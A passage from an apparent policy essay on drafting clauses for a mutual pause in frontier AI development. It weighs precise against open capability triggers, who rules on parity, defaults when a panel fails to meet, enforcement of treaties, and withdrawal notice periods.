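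The results support the narrower claim that a clear line between compliance and violation makes each party's own conduct more likely to decide whether the pause holds. This applies when each party prefers the pause to a race and knows that one violation will end it for everyone. The other parties' reaction to a violation must therefore be almost as certain as the €15 loss. Two governments that deal with each other for years could perhaps achieve that certainty more easily than ten students, but they also have far more to gain from cheating.

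### Precise or open wording

Parties can game a precise trigger. If an activating trigger were set at a gap of 3 points, a rival could keep the measured gap at 3.1 by withholding its best model or leaving a weakness uncorrected, and both sides would continue at full speed. The measure also becomes outdated, as benchmarks in this field do within months. A court or panel with power only to apply the number would then have to enforce a rule that no longer served its purpose.

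Open wording, such as "comparable capability", can cover unforeseen developments better, but someone has to decide what it means. If the party bound by the duty decides, it will tend to choose the meaning that suits it. A court can require that party to act in good faith, but this is a weak constraint when informed people honestly disagree. Vague wording also weakens the parties' expectation that rivals will comply, because nobody can distinguish a rival that is cheating from one that reads the clause differently.

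Both approaches are harder to apply when the consequences are expensive. If a finding of parity would halt development worth billions, a company will resist any measurement that supports it, and even independent experts may hesitate to make it. Microsoft and OpenAI removed the financial consequences from their AGI clause before anyone had to rule on it. A drafter can reduce this reluctance by attaching a smaller duty to the first finding, such as stopping only the largest training runs for a month, and requiring a full pause if a second test confirms parity. The disadvantage is that the parties keep advancing in the meantime.

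One good reply is that a clause doesn't need perfect wording if it fixes who decides and what happens if they don't. The numbers can then create a presumption that the panel can correct when the measure fails. This suits the way courts treat expert determinations, since a judge who knows nothing about AI can still check whether the panel answered the right question by the deadline. The gun clause of 1936 also shows the value of a default. The limit rose when the date passed without agreement, so nobody had to accuse Japan of anything or persuade it to answer.

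But a default only helps if it leaves the party that causes the delay worse off. In the sample clause, the test result stands if the panel fails to rule. If that result shows no parity, a party that wants to keep racing can gain by keeping the panel from meeting. The clause would be safer if it appointed substitute members in advance and let the remaining members rule without an absent one. A party could also prevent any test by refusing access. The sample clause presumes parity in that case, but this solves the problem only under an activating trigger.

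Choosing who decides whether the trigger has been met also leaves open what happens when a government ignores the decision. Arms control treaties rarely give a court power to order compliance, so the usual response to a serious breach is for the other side to stop complying too. The threat to do so is credible because the other side would want to resume development anyway, but carrying it out ends the pause. It deters a government only if that government prefers a joint pause to a race and expects its rival to discover the breach quickly. The procedure can help reveal breaches through inspections and regular tests, but it cannot make a government prefer a joint pause.

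A contract also cannot stop its parties from agreeing to change the clause. Two companies that both regret a pause can cancel their contract even if the public would be worse off. A statute is harder to change because the companies would have to persuade a legislature, and a treaty with several members could require all of them to consent.

A party could also withdraw from the treaty. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty allowed this on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened a country's supreme interests. The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months, so a pause treaty with the same notice period would bind a departing leader for about as long as its lead was likely to last. An American government might refuse to sign it for that reason. With no notice period, however, either side could escape a finding of parity by withdrawing on the day the panel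 met.
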